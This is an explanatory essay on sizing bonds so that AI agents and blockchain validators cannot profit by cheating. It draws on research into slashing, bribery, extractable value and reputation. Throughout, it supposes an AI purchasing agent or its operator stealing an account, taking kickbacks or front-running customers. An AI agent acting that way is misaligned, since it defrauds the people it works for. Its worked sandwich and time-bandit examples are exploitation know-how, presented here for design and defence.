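# Bounding the Profit an AI Agent Could Extract by Defecting

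## The rule that cheating must cost more than it pays

A bond is money that someone deposits before doing a job and loses if they break the rules. Economists have long studied bonds as a way to keep employees and officials honest. Designers of blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers whose owners need not trust one another, have built financial systems on bonds. Bonds might also be used to control AI agents, which are programs that spend money, place orders and deal with strangers on someone's behalf. A program can't be jailed, but its operator can post a bond and lose it if the program cheats. The size of the bond needed depends on how much the agent could gain by cheating.

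Suppose a company hires an AI purchasing agent from an outside operator. The agent controls an account holding $50,000 of the company's money, and the operator has posted a $10,000 bond. If the agent sends the whole $50,000 to an account that the operator secretly owns, the operator forfeits the bond and gains $40,000 overall. The bond does deter a theft of $2,000. But because the operator forfeits the same $10,000 however much is stolen, an operator who decides to steal at all has a reason to take everything.

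A blockchain can enforce a bond automatically. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money according to its code, so a contract could hold the operator's $10,000 and pay it to the company on proof of theft. Blockchain developers call this automatic forfeiture slashing, and they usually call the bond a stake. Slashing usually targets validators, the parties that check and sign a blockchain's transactions. If a validator signs two conflicting versions of the ledger, the signatures prove the violation, and the software can take its stake without a judge.

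### Two bounds

The rule that the $10,000 bond fails is an inequality. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, write it for blockchains as

cost of corruption > profit from corruption.

The rule requires the cost of corruption, which is the least any attacker must spend or lose to make the system fail, to exceed the profit from corruption, which is the most any attacker could extract by making it fail. If each possible attack *a* has cost C(*a*) and gain G(*a*), the rule is min C(*a*) > max G(*a*).

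Requiring the cheapest attack to cost more than the most lucrative one earns is stricter than necessary. If one attack costs $60,000 and earns $50,000, and another costs $5,000 and earns $100, neither is profitable, but the rule is still broken because $5,000 is less than $50,000. The rule avoids comparing each attack's earnings with its own cost, which would require a complete list of attacks that nobody has.

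Nobody can directly observe the minimum cost of cheating or the maximum profit from it, so the designer uses a lower bound L on the cost and an upper bound U on the profit. If L is greater than U, the system is safe against anyone who attacks for profit. Overcautious bounds waste money because the operator locks up a larger bond than the job needs. Setting L too high or U too low is dangerous because the system can then pass this test even though cheating is profitable.

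Of these two mistakes, the one about profit is easier to make and harder to notice. Slashing guarantees a minimum cost, because the operator loses the $10,000 bond whatever method it uses to steal. (This holds only if the party that gains also loses the bond or has to compensate whoever does. A hacker who hijacks the agent does neither.) Slashing doesn't limit the profit. An auditor who studies the purchasing agent and finds a way to steal $8,000 has shown that the maximum profit is *at least* $8,000, but the designer needs an upper bound. If the auditor therefore reports that a $10,000 bond is enough, the error will go unnoticed until somebody steals more than that by emptying the account.

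A generous upper bound on an attacker's profit is easy to state but can be useless. a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* gives a simple upper bound, the total value of the assets that a system secures. By Deb and colleagues' figures, the Ethereum blockchain carried about $410 billion in assets in June 2023, and its validators had staked about $33 billion. An attack that breaks the ledger's consistency exposes at least a third of the stake to slashing, so the cost of corruption was about $11 billion. Measured against total assets, Ethereum failed the test by a factor of 37. Deb and colleagues conclude that the total greatly overstates what an attacker could take and look for a tighter bound. The total can also be too low, since an attacker may have placed side bets on the system's failure.

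### Bribes and collusion

Computer scientists had ways of judging such systems before anyone compared costs with profits. The oldest, the Byzantine model, assumes that at most a fixed share of the participants, often a third, will misbehave in any way, while the rest follow the rules. This suits a company that keeps copies of a database on its own servers, because it can estimate how many machines might fail at once and buy enough spares. When strangers may join, the estimate has to cover how likely somebody is to acquire more than the permitted share. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) says that this question "makes no sense without an economic model". Once somebody exceeds that share, the protection may disappear completely. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) observes that Bitcoin's security method is provably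 sound against small attackers, but that an attacker large enough to succeed pays nothing.

Game theorists ask whether honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each participant does best by following the rules if all the others do. This test accounts for incentives but not for an outsider who changes them. It also assumes that each participant decides alone, so it doesn't cover cartels.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a scheme, credited to Andrew Miller, that exposes the gap. Suppose the goods that the purchasing agent paid for have not arrived, and a group of checkers votes on whether they have. Each checker who votes with the majority earns $100, so anyone who expects the others to vote "no" should vote "no" too, which makes honesty an equilibrium. Now a briber promises to pay $101 to every checker who votes "yes", but only if "no" wins.

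| A checker's vote | Most others vote "no" (the truth) | Most others vote "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | $100 | $0 |
| "Yes", with no bribe on offer | $0 | $100 |
| "Yes", with the bribe on offer | $101 | $100 |

The bribe makes voting "yes" pay more, however the others vote. Every checker who cares only about money therefore votes "yes", the false answer wins, and the briber owes nothing. The briber must convince the checkers that the money is there, and can do so by putting the funds in a smart contract.

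Bonds change this, but how much depends on what triggers the forfeit. Buterin discusses a version in which voters who end up in the minority lose a deposit. The briber must then promise more than the deposit, but a successful attack still costs nothing, because the bribed voters finish in the majority. Bonds offer stronger protection when voters forfeit them because outside evidence proves they lied. If each of nine checkers has bonded $10,000 and loses it whenever a delivery record shows that they lied, the briber has to pay each of them more than $10,000 even when the lie wins. Five votes make a majority, so the attack costs over $50,000. a16z crypto makes the same calculation for blockchains in which a third of the validators can break the ledger. With N validators staking S each, corruption costs at least N/3 × S.

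The comparison of cost with profit applies to any attacker, so it covers bribery and collusion. The attacker could be one validator, a cartel or an outsider paying bribes, and the designer has to find which of them could cheat most cheaply. For AI agents, the weak point is the delivery record. People often rely on a vote of checkers because there is no proof of delivery.

### Why security costs grow with the prize

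The idea of making dishonesty unprofitable is older than blockchains. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how to keep police and auditors from taking bribes. They proposed making the job worth more than the bribe and recovering the extra pay through an entry fee, which is effectively a bond. Ethereum's early developers reached a similar position around 2015. Buterin complained that Bitcoin had "virtually no cryptoeconomic security margin at all", because the parties that maintain its ledger post no deposits they could lose.

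*Trust at Scale* (Budish 2024) turns this complaint into an argument about price, using three equations. Budish first circulated the argument in 2018. Bitcoin's ledger grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes. Computers called miners compete to add each block, and the winner is paid for it. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent blocks and so spend the same coins twice.

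Let N be the amount of honest computing power, c the cost of running one unit of it for the time one block takes, and *p* the payment per block. Miners can enter freely, so they keep joining until their costs use up the payment:

N × c = *p*.

An attacker has to run A times the honest computing power for the length of *t* blocks. For the attack not to pay, its cost must exceed the prize V:

A × *t* × N × c > V.

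Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*p* > V / (A × *t*).

In Budish's base case, the attacker spreads fraudulent payments over an hour, and the recipients wait another hour before they hand over the goods. The cheapest attack then uses 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power for about 14 blocks. Since 1.43 × 14 is about 20, each block payment must be at least a twentieth of the prize. To deter a $1 billion theft, the system has to pay miners $50 million every ten minutes, or $7.2 billion a day and about $2.6 trillion a year. A $40 billion prize would require annual payments roughly equal to the world's economic output in 2023.

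Actual payments have averaged about $250,000 per block, which under the same assumptions would deter only thefts below $5 million. Budish argues that Bitcoin has survived because an attacker might also lose the value of specialized mining machines if the attack wrecked the currency.

Even these sums may make the defender look safer than it is. A successful attacker also collects the block payments, which Budish proves cover the entire cost of the attack under ideal conditions for the attacker. Bribing miners can also be cheaper than buying machines. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) shows that when mining is spread among many small participants, each bears so little of the resulting harm that a modest payment is enough to bribe them.

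A bond deters cheating more cheaply than Bitcoin mining does, because miners continuously spend money they can't recover, whereas an honest operator gets the bond back and pays only for having the capital tied up. If capital costs 10% a year, a $50,000 bond costs the operator $5,000 a year. Budish estimates that putting the attacker's capital at risk, and not just the running costs, would make Bitcoin's security about 2,500 times cheaper. But the bond must still grow in proportion to what the agent could gain by cheating. If the purchasing agent's account held $50 million, the required bond and its yearly cost would both be a thousand times larger.

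Budish argues that this proportion does not apply to courts and police, because one court system can deter many crimes. An operator with a known name and assets that a court can seize has more to lose than its bond, while an anonymous operator may have only the bond at stake.

### The chance of getting away with it

All these sums assume that a cheat is caught and forfeits the bond. If that happens only with probability *q*, the expected loss is *q* times the bond, so a bond B deters a gain G only if B > G/*q*. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, derive this result for workers who post bonds with their employers. To deter a $50,000 theft, the bond must exceed $100,000 if the chance of forfeiture is one in two, and $500,000 if it is one in ten.

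The figures fall a little if a thief who is caught also has to give the money back. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* summarizes Becker and Stigler's argument as a requirement that the official stand to lose at least (1 − *q*)/*q* times the bribe. That makes $50,000 at even odds of being caught and $450,000 at one in ten. *TEE-BFT* (2025) uses the same ratio to estimate the penalty needed to keep data-center operators honest. It compares each conspirator's share of the loot, multiplied by the chance of escape, with the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. The penalty includes legal exposure and a fall in the company's share price, neither of which anyone has to deposit in advance.

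Detection alone is not enough to stop cheating. Olken describes a field experiment in Indonesia in which some villages building roads learned that a government audit was certain, instead of the usual 4% chance. Missing spending on the main road items fell only from about 28% to 19%. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but it was mostly faulty paperwork, and little of it would have supported a punishment.

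Blockchains face a technical version of the same difficulty. According to Budish and colleagues, slashing requires proof that identifies the guilty, delivery of that proof before the attacker can withdraw the stake, and agreement among the honest participants on the resulting ledger. They prove that slashing can fail when messages may be delayed without limit. It can also fail when an attacker controls two-thirds of the stake. With AI agents, proof will often be unavailable. Conflicting signatures prove mathematically that a validator cheated, but a purchasing agent that picks a worse supplier in return for a kickback leaves a record that looks like poor judgement.

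In theory, a larger bond can make up for weak detection. Dickens and colleagues note that employers hardly ever use this approach and instead spend heavily on monitoring. They attribute this mostly to legal limits on penalties and damage to morale. They add that whoever would collect a large bond has a motive to make false accusations, and that problem would also arise with software.

To isolate the size of the gain, the remaining calculations set *q*, the chance of punishment, to 1. This assumes that every defection is detected and that the defector forfeits the whole bond. If the true chance is lower, the required bond is larger by a factor of 1/*q*.

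## What counts as profit from defection

If punishment is assumed to be certain, only the gain remains unknown. The profit from corruption is the most that any attacker could gain, before subtracting the lost bond, bribes and other expenses of the attack, which count toward the cost of corruption. Deb and colleagues include every source of income: rewards that the system itself pays, money taken from the people and applications that rely on it, and winnings from bets placed elsewhere. When several parties act together, the profit is their combined gain. If a supplier overcharges the purchasing agent's employer by $5,000 and gives the operator $2,000 of that as a kickback, the profit is $5,000.

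### Value held, losses and stolen goods

Reports of thefts usually give the account balance, the victim's loss, the nominal value of the stolen goods or the thief's proceeds, but none of these is automatically the profit from corruption. Suppose a company's account holds $50,000, and the operator has the agent order $30,000 worth of laptops, collects them and resells them for $18,000. The company loses $35,000, including $5,000 because its staff have no computers. The maximum profit is at least $50,000, because the operator could have sent itself the whole balance, and it is higher if the account has an overdraft.

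The figures differ even more when the stolen goods are hard to sell. In September 2026 an attacker broke into Fetch.ai, NuNet and SingularityNET, three linked AI-themed cryptocurrency projects. Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, reports that the attacker took 8.7 million existing tokens, called FET, from Fetch.ai's bridge, a system for moving tokens between blockchains. The attacker also created about 2.3 billion new tokens of four other kinds. The FET sold for about $1.2 million, and its price fell by 5%. The new tokens together brought in only $420,000 because there were few buyers and the prices collapsed. Half a billion of one kind, CGV, sold for $30. The attacker also took $289,575 from a payroll contract and emptied 16 wallets, bringing the total to about $2.25 million.

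The security firm PeckShield valued the attacker's holdings at $16.77 million, over seven times as much. Most of that was 198 million unsold AGIX tokens, which it valued at $14.42 million by multiplying their number by the quoted price. At the same price, the 900 million AGIX that the attacker created would have been worth $65 million, and creating more would have raised that figure without bringing in any money. The collapse also hurt everyone who owned the older tokens, but their losses didn't enrich the attacker.

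The value a system holds can also overstate what an attacker gets. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on voting tokens and used the votes to take control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker got $1.8 million out before validators paused the blockchains involved.

Realized proceeds are the closest measure of gain, but they show only what one attacker managed on one occasion, so they are a lower bound on the maximum. If Neutron's validators had reacted more slowly, the same $20,200 might have yielded far more than $1.8 million. A designer who needs an upper bound has to start with what the system exposes, then exclude the parts nobody could take and explain why.

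### Narrowing the bound for a blockchain

Deb and colleagues wanted to explain why nobody had successfully attacked Ethereum, even though it held assets worth many times what its validators had staked. They offer four upper bounds on what an attacker could gain from a proof-of-stake blockchain, each counting less as profit than the one before.

Suppose a blockchain holds $100 billion in assets and has $9 billion staked. Corrupting it costs a third of the stake, or $3 billion. If all the assets count as possible loot, the profit is $100 billion, and the blockchain fails the test badly.

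However, corrupt validators can't award themselves other people's coins, because every participant running the full software checks each new block and rejects any that breaks the rules. Deb and colleagues warn that attackers can still profit by publishing two competing histories, called forks, that are both valid. In one, they send coins to an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for dollars, and collect the dollars. In the other, the coins never leave their account. If people settle on the second history, the attackers have both the dollars and the coins.

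The trick depends on timing. If the rival history appears long after the original, everyone knows which came first and ignores the latecomer. Confusion is possible only for a while, which Deb and colleagues call the reversion period. Let T be its length and v(x) the value of a payment x. The profit is then at most

the sum of v(x) over all payments made between *t* and *t* + T,

taken at whatever starting time *t* makes the sum largest. If T is one hour and the busiest hour sees $8 billion in payments, the bound falls to $8 billion.

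Many of those payments are harmless to undo. When two people swap one token for another on the same blockchain, erasing the swap returns both tokens to their original owners. A payment is exposed only if it triggers something outside the blockchain that isn't undone with it, such as an exchange paying out dollars or a bridge releasing tokens on another blockchain. Suppose exposed payments account for $2 billion of the $8 billion.

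Recipients can also protect themselves by not paying out until the reversion period has passed. A bridge must wait longer, because corrupt validators on the receiving blockchain might delay the message that warns of a rival history. If recipients of $1.5 billion wait, $500 million remains exposed, and the bound would fall to zero if everybody waited.

| What the bound counts | Upper bound on profit | Below the $3 billion cost? |
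|---|---|---|
| All assets held | $100 billion | No |
| All payments within the reversion period | $8 billion | No |
| Only payments that trigger an irreversible action elsewhere | $2 billion | Yes |
| Only those whose recipients did not wait | $0.5 billion | Yes |

### Where the narrower bounds can fail

The drop from $100 billion to $8 billion depends on people being able to recognize a false entry, which they could not do in the September 2026 theft. Rekt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, reports that valid bridge signatures authorized most of the new tokens, so the software accepted them. Similarly, if an AI agent has the password to a bank account, the bank treats its instructions as genuine, and the designer has to go back to counting the whole balance as potential profit.

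The length of the reversion period matters just as much. Deb and colleagues give no figure for it, saying only that it can be much shorter than the weeks or months during which stakes can be slashed, and that many independent observers comparing their observations would shorten it. If the invented blockchain handles $2 billion an hour in irreversible payments, it passes the test only if people can agree on the true history within an hour and a half. A longer period could push the total payments above the value of all the assets, since the same coins can change hands several times.

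Frauds that leave no conflicting signatures can stay hidden for much longer. Rekt describes a flaw in Nomic, a system that issues bitcoin-backed tokens, which let somebody create about 40 unbacked ones. This went undiscovered for 74 days, and by then the equivalent of about 18 bitcoins had gone into a service that hides where money came from. Kickbacks from a supplier could also stay hidden. The relevant window is then the time until an audit finds the pattern, if one ever does.

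Waiting protects recipients only if people stick with the earlier history, and sometimes they don't. In August 2026 an attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token on the Cronos blockchain and borrowed against it. Validators then erased 10,961 blocks to undo the theft. By Rekt's figures, this recovered $111.2 million of the $120.4 million borrowed, but $9.19 million had already left the blockchain. White's *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* gives lower figures of more than $75 million borrowed and about $6 million cashed out. The case supports the idea that attackers keep only what they move off the blockchain before the theft is undone. But an honest exchange that had waited and then paid dollars for coins sent in one of the erased blocks would have lost the coins. White notes that halting the blockchain was relatively easy because Cronos has few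 validators and Crypto.com controls many of them.

Ordinary traffic can understate how much an attacker could gain. Deb and colleagues suggest measuring how much flows out through exchanges and bridges during the reversion period, but an attacker can exceed the usual flow. It can bring its own coins, sell $5 billion of them in that period, and then switch to the history in which it never sold them. Past traffic limits the profit only if the exchanges enforce a matching limit on withdrawals. Similarly, if the purchasing agent normally spends $3,000 between weekly reviews, that doesn't show how much it could spend in a week when it meant to steal.

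Ignoring trades that stay on the blockchain can also understate an attacker's profit, because erasing a trade restores who owned what but not the earlier prices. Suppose an attacker swaps $100 million of one token for another, whose price then falls by 30% within the hour. By switching histories, the attacker gets the original $100 million back and leaves the seller with tokens worth $70 million. The attacker is $30 million better off without receiving any payment that the narrower bounds would count. Rewriting history also lets validators rearrange other people's transactions for profit.

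The last reduction, from $2 billion to $500 million, depends on what recipients say about their own habits. Deb and colleagues acknowledge that an exchange could claim to wait while paying out at once, which is quicker for its customers. They propose an insurance market, in which the amount of cover bought would show how much is exposed. Recipients who want to pay out immediately would buy cover in advance, and if an attack happened, they would be compensated from the guilty validators' stakes. If the design set aside two-thirds of each stake for insurance, the invented blockchain could offer at most $2 billion of cover, and recipients who couldn't get any would have to wait. The system would destroy the other $1 billion of the forfeited stake. That protects recipients who neither wait nor insure, as long as the attackers couldn't take more than $1 billion from them.

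All the bounds share two gaps. They cover only attacks that create conflicting histories, so they leave out what a group of validators might earn by halting the blockchain or blocking particular users. And they count only payments on the blockchain, although the definition of profit also includes outside bets. Suppose the attackers of the invented blockchain hold $10 billion in contracts that pay out when its currency falls. If the attack cuts the price by 40%, they collect $4 billion on top of the $500 million from exposed payments. The total exceeds the $3 billion cost, and a blockchain that passed the test comfortably turns out to be worth attacking. A complete upper bound has to be

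exposed payments + the most that outside bets could pay.

Nobody can calculate the second term from the ledger, because the bets may be on other markets and under other names. The fall in price can't replace slashing, because it hurts honest and dishonest validators alike, as Deb and colleagues point out.

### Counting the honest income given up

So far the sums have compared theft with earning nothing. An operator with a steady contract gives up future fees when it steals, and that loss can deter it in the same way as a bond. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, build this into a model of AI agents that sell services and collect ratings. An agent's score and the length of its record determine how much business, *v*, customers entrust to it in each period. In every period it either works honestly or steals what it can and starts again with a poor reputation. In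 slightly simplified notation, its income for the period is

honest: *f* × *v* − *a* × *s* × *v* − the cost of good service

cheating: (θ − *s*) × *v* − *r*.

Here *f* is the fee per dollar handled, *s* is the bond per dollar handled, *a* is the cost of tying up one dollar of bond for a period, θ is the share of the business the agent can steal, and *r* is the cost of starting again. Gatta and colleagues define the temptation to cheat as the value of cheating now, including later earnings from the damaged position, minus the value of staying honest.

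Future income is worth less than income today, so if a dollar next month is worth β dollars now, a steady monthly income of *y* is worth *y*/(1 − β). Suppose the purchasing agent handles $50,000 a month, its operator earns a 2% fee, and tying up the $10,000 bond costs 1% a month. Ignoring the cost of doing the work, the operator earns $1,000 − $100 = $900 a month. If β is 0.995, that income is worth $180,000, far more than the $40,000 the operator would gain by stealing the account and losing the bond. The bond is now enough, although it was too small when theft was the only consideration. If β is 0.97, perhaps because the operator expects the contract to end soon, the future income is worth only $30,000, so theft is more profitable.

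Theft also pays if the operator can easily start again under another name. Even a patient operator loses only about $5,300 in income if a new agent can win back the same business in six months. Gatta and colleagues point to ERC-8004, a standard proposed for Ethereum in August 2025, which gives AI agents a public identity and a record of ratings but doesn't tie them to a verified person. They also show that, other things being equal, an agent that keeps part of its reputation after cheating has a stronger incentive to cheat than one that has to start from nothing.

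A good reputation can itself increase the temptation, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a long record. When reputations change slowly, temptation grows with the volume of business if

(θ − *s*) × (1 − β) > *f* − *a* × *s*.

If the impatient operator's monthly business doubled, along with the bond and fees, theft would bring in another $40,000 but honest work would be worth only $30,000 more. For the patient operator, honest work would be worth $180,000 more after the same doubling.

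In the model, a larger bond can make defection more tempting. It makes theft less profitable, but it also makes honest work more expensive, because the operator has to tie up more capital every month. For the patient operator, each extra dollar of bond reduces the value of theft by $1 and the value of honest work by $2, since tying up that dollar costs 1 cent a month, which has a present value of $2 when β is 0.995. Doubling the bond to $20,000 lowers the value of theft from $40,000 to $30,000 and the value of honesty from $180,000 to $160,000. The advantage of honesty therefore shrinks from $140,000 to $130,000.

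This happens only when *a* is greater than 1 − β, meaning that tying up capital costs more than the operator's own discount rate. The agent must also have much more business than it would have after a restart. In Gatta and colleagues' example, where the operator would cheat again after restarting, the agent would need about 200 times as much business, given the figures above. The result also assumes that each job barely changes the agent's reputation and that the cost of capital rises in proportion to the bond.

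Under the same assumptions, a larger bond never turns an honest operator into a cheat, because it increases temptation only for operators who are already clearly better off being honest. The proof assumes that honest work remains profitable after the operator pays for the bond. If the cost of the bond exceeded the fees, a larger bond might create new reasons to cheat, a case that Gatta and colleagues leave for later work. They also solved the full model on a computer, using invented figures, and found that larger bonds generally reduced the range of situations in which cheating paid. In one set of runs, no such situations remained when the bond was raised from nothing to 30% of the business handled. However, larger bonds also gave honest agents less reason to put effort into their work.

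The future fees an operator would lose by defecting can justify a smaller bond, but a designer can safely subtract only the minimum loss from the profit. Working out that minimum requires knowing how long the contract would have lasted, how patient the operator is and how quickly it could return under another name. An operator about to lose the contract has almost no future fees at stake, and a hacker who takes over the agent has none, so in those cases the safe amount to subtract is zero.

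## What a privileged position is worth

A validator can profit from its position without publishing two competing histories, because it chooses which pending transactions go into the next block and in what order. It can also insert its own transactions and delay or leave out other people's. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) called the money available from these powers miner extractable value (MEV). Researchers now say "maximal" instead of "miner" because other parties can hold the same powers.

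### A sandwich trade

The standard example takes place on an automated exchange, a smart contract that holds reserves of two assets and trades with anyone. In a common design, the two reserves *x* and *y* must always multiply to the same constant. A trader who pays in Δx therefore receives the Δy that satisfies

(*x* + Δx) × (*y* − Δy) = *x* × *y*.

Each purchase makes the next one more expensive. Suppose the exchange holds $1 million and 1 million tokens and charges no fees. A customer sends an order to spend $100,000, which would buy 90,909 tokens. An attacker sees the pending order, buys before it goes through and sells right after.

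| Step | Dollars in reserve | Tokens in reserve | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| Attacker spends $100,000 | 1,100,000 | 909,091 | 90,909 tokens |
| Customer spends $100,000 | 1,200,000 | 833,333 | 75,758 tokens |
| Attacker sells 90,909 tokens | 1,081,967 | 924,242 | $118,033 |

The attacker makes $18,033, and the customer gets 15,152 fewer tokens. With $1 million to spend, the attacker would make about $75,600, so the profit also depends on capital, which attackers can borrow. Customers can protect themselves by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. If this customer sets it at 90,000, 1% below the expected amount, the attacker can make at most about $1,100, however much capital it has.

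### The formal definition

Babel and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, turn this into a general measure. Take a party P with a set of accounts, a current state *s* of the blockchain, and the set of all block sequences that P is able to produce from that state. The extractable value is

EV = max over those sequences of the sum over P's accounts of (final balance − starting balance).

MEV is the same quantity when P has the block producer's powers. The producer can use any pending transaction and add any it can validly create, but it can't alter other people's transactions because they are digitally signed.

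The value of a privileged position depends heavily on which powers P has. In the example, a validator with $100,000 that can insert its own trades can extract $18,033. If it could only reorder pending transactions, it could extract nothing, because the example has only one pending transaction.

The value of a privileged position also depends on every contract that reads or trades with the exchange. Babel and colleagues describe a contract that takes a bet of 100 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and pays back 200 if the exchange holds more ETH than tokens at any point before a deadline. Suppose the exchange holds 900 ETH and 1,600 tokens, and nobody has any orders pending. A validator could extract nothing from the exchange alone, but the betting contract lets it gain 100 ETH in a single block. It places the bet, spends slightly more than 300 ETH on tokens so that the exchange holds more ETH than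 tokens, collects the winnings and sells the tokens back.

Babel and colleagues call a new contract safe to add, to within a tolerance ε, if MEV afterwards is at most (1 + ε) times MEV before. The betting contract fails this test for every ε, since MEV was zero before. The result also depends on the state. If the exchange's reserves were a hundred times larger, tipping the balance would take more than 30,000 ETH. Anyone can add a contract to a public blockchain, so an upper bound that is correct when calculated may later become wrong.

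Even for a fixed set of contracts, the definition covers only what P can extract from the current state. Babel and colleagues give the example of a transaction that pays a miner 1 ETH now but would pay 10 ETH after someone else changes a contract. Finding the best time to act would require knowing everyone else's strategy.

*A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (2026) takes a more cautious approach by counting what an attacker can drain from a chosen set of contracts, whether or not the attacker keeps it. If the set includes every contract, the total is at least as large as the attacker's gain, so it can serve as an upper bound. However, the paper's definition assumes that token prices stay fixed throughout the attack.

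### How much depends on skill

The formula assumes that somebody finds the best sequence. In practice, specialists called searchers look for profitable sequences and pay to have them included. *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes potential value from realized value, which is what searchers capture. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) compared the sandwich attacks that took place on one exchange with an earlier simulation of the best possible ones, and found that attackers had captured 62 of the 98 ETH available.

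A party that sees other people's transactions can partly make up for a lack of skill by copying them. Qin and colleagues wrote a program that takes a pending transaction, substitutes its own address for the sender's, and runs the copy privately to check whether it would make money. This requires no analysis of why the transaction is profitable. In 32 months of Ethereum records, the program found 188,365 transactions that somebody could have copied, for a total profit of $35.4 million. Each check took about 0.2 seconds.

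### What searchers have taken

The first measurements counted only trades that were easy to identify. Daian and colleagues looked for single transactions that made several trades and left the trader with more of every asset involved. They found over $6 million in such profits on Ethereum by early 2019 and called this a lower bound.

Qin and colleagues searched Ethereum's ledger from December 2018 to August 2021 for three patterns and found $540.5 million in profit:

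- $277.0 million from arbitrage, which means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive.
- $174.3 million from sandwich attacks.
- $89.2 million from liquidations, in which somebody repays a failing loan and receives the borrower's collateral at a discount.

The count included a sandwich only if all three trades appeared in one block and the attacker sold roughly the amount it had bought. It misses attacks spread over several blocks and may include some coincidences.

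Some of the largest profits come from trades in which a searcher buys on a blockchain exchange, where the purchase is public, and sells on a conventional one, whose records are private. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, estimated the value of the private sales from prices on Binance, a large conventional exchange, at the time when each searcher typically appeared to sell. They attributed $233.8 million to 19 searchers between August 2023 and March 2025, about three-quarters of it to just three of them.

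*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) studied sandwich attacks on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026, concentrating on trades that had some protection against them. The researchers looked for automated traders that repeatedly bought before another person's trade and sold the same amount soon afterwards, including in later blocks. They found 28 million attacks on Solana, which made $383.4 million before fees and $345.2 million after. On Ethereum they found 30,607 attacks, which made $254,566 after fees.

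Heimbach and colleagues found no attacks on Arbitrum and Monad, although those blockchains protect trades in much the same way as two others where attacks occurred. They warn that a count of attacks measures what attackers do now, not what they could do.

Profit after fees can also understate what a position is worth, because competing searchers pass much of their gain to whoever orders the transactions. Heimbach and colleagues studied attacks on private trades that became visible when Ethereum discarded the block containing them. When the trades also reappeared in the public queue, attackers spent 76% of their gross profit on fees, and the median attack earned one cent. When the trades were visible only in the discarded block, attackers spent 11% on fees, and the median attack earned $37. If the searcher and the validator work together, the designer should count the gross profit.

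Parties other than validators also have valuable positions. On Solana, groups that allocate stake to validators withdrew it from validators that seemed to be helping attackers. The share of attacks that occurred in the blocks of validators with unusually high numbers of attacks fell from 50% to 2%, but about 20,000 attacks a day continued. By then the victims were mostly users of a few trading apps, although the data doesn't prove that the apps leaked users' orders.

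On Ethereum, 62.7% of victims had appeared in auctions that show private orders to searchers. Auction rules allow searchers to trade after the customer but forbid sandwiches. One auction hides some details of each order, while another mixes real orders with decoys. A searcher who watches both can match their entries to identify the real orders and recover some of the hidden details.

Sandwich attacks are seldom profitable when the attacker can't see pending orders. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined apparent sandwiches on networks with private queues between January and September 2025 and found median profits close to zero. But attackers can still exploit customers whose trades are predictable. Heimbach and colleagues describe three accounts on the Base blockchain that made similar trades about every two minutes, which allowed an attacker to buy in advance without seeing any orders.

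### Why a bond for a typical block is too small

*Slow and Steady* (2026) reviews data from MEV-Boost, an auction in which specialists bid to arrange the blocks of Ethereum validators. The median block was worth $84.96, and 90% were worth less than $345.34, but the most valuable was worth $3,149,321. An operator who plans to cheat once can wait for a block worth millions, so a bond has to cover the largest opportunity that may come up, even though $10,000 would cover nearly every block.

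Old blocks may also be worth rewriting. Daian and colleagues call this a time-bandit attack. In their example, a token rises from $1 to $3 over a day in which people buy $1 million worth at the old price on an automated exchange. An attacker who rewrites that day's blocks can take every buyer's place and make $2 million. Renting enough computing power to rewrite a day of Ethereum cost about $1.78 million in March 2019, which would have left a profit of about $220,000. The attacker profits because it knows how the price moved afterwards, so none of the blocks needed to contain a $2 million opportunity when it was made.

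A large enough prize can tempt even a small participant. Qin and colleagues calculate that a miner with 10% of Ethereum's computing power would have profited from rewriting a block whose MEV was more than four times the standard reward. At least 2,407 blocks in their data exceeded that level. The highest MEV in a single block was about $4.1 million, or 617 times the reward, which was enough to tempt a miner with 0.1% of the computing power.

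Ethereum has since replaced miners with validators, whose bonds have to cover the MEV in every block that they could still rewrite, including gains that depend on later price changes. The upper bound in the previous section therefore needs another term:

exposed payments + outside bets + MEV over the reversion period.

### Lawful profits

Much of this money comes from ordinary trading, so it may seem wrong to count it as profit from defection. Arbitrage, which brings prices on different exchanges into line, makes up just over half of Qin and colleagues' total. Liquidations keep lenders solvent. Mancino and Sevim therefore say that MEV is not uniformly harmful, whereas *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) calls its extraction "fundamentally an abuse of ordering power". Daian and colleagues note that traders may legally react faster than others to public news, but that a broker who trades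 ahead of its own customers is often breaking the law. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reports that the European Union's market-abuse guidelines for cryptocurrency list MEV among the practices that need specific attention.

The objection is right about the totals, which measure what a position makes possible and not how much of it would break an agreement. What matters for a bond is how much more the agent can make by breaking the rules:

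gain from defection = EV using every available action − EV using only permitted actions.

Suppose the token in the sandwich example also trades elsewhere for $1. Someone who waits for the customer's purchase is permitted to buy tokens elsewhere and sell them to the exchange at the higher price, making $9,091. An attacker who also buys $100,000 of tokens before the customer does makes $24,242. The difference, $15,152, is the value of the tokens the customer lost.

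Profits that are lawful for others can't be subtracted in this way when the attacker has to break the rules to get them. The arbitrage in an old block may have been legitimate for the trader who made it, but a validator who rewrites the block to take it is defecting, so the whole amount counts as profit from defecting. This is one reason Qin and colleagues consider even useful arbitrage a design flaw.

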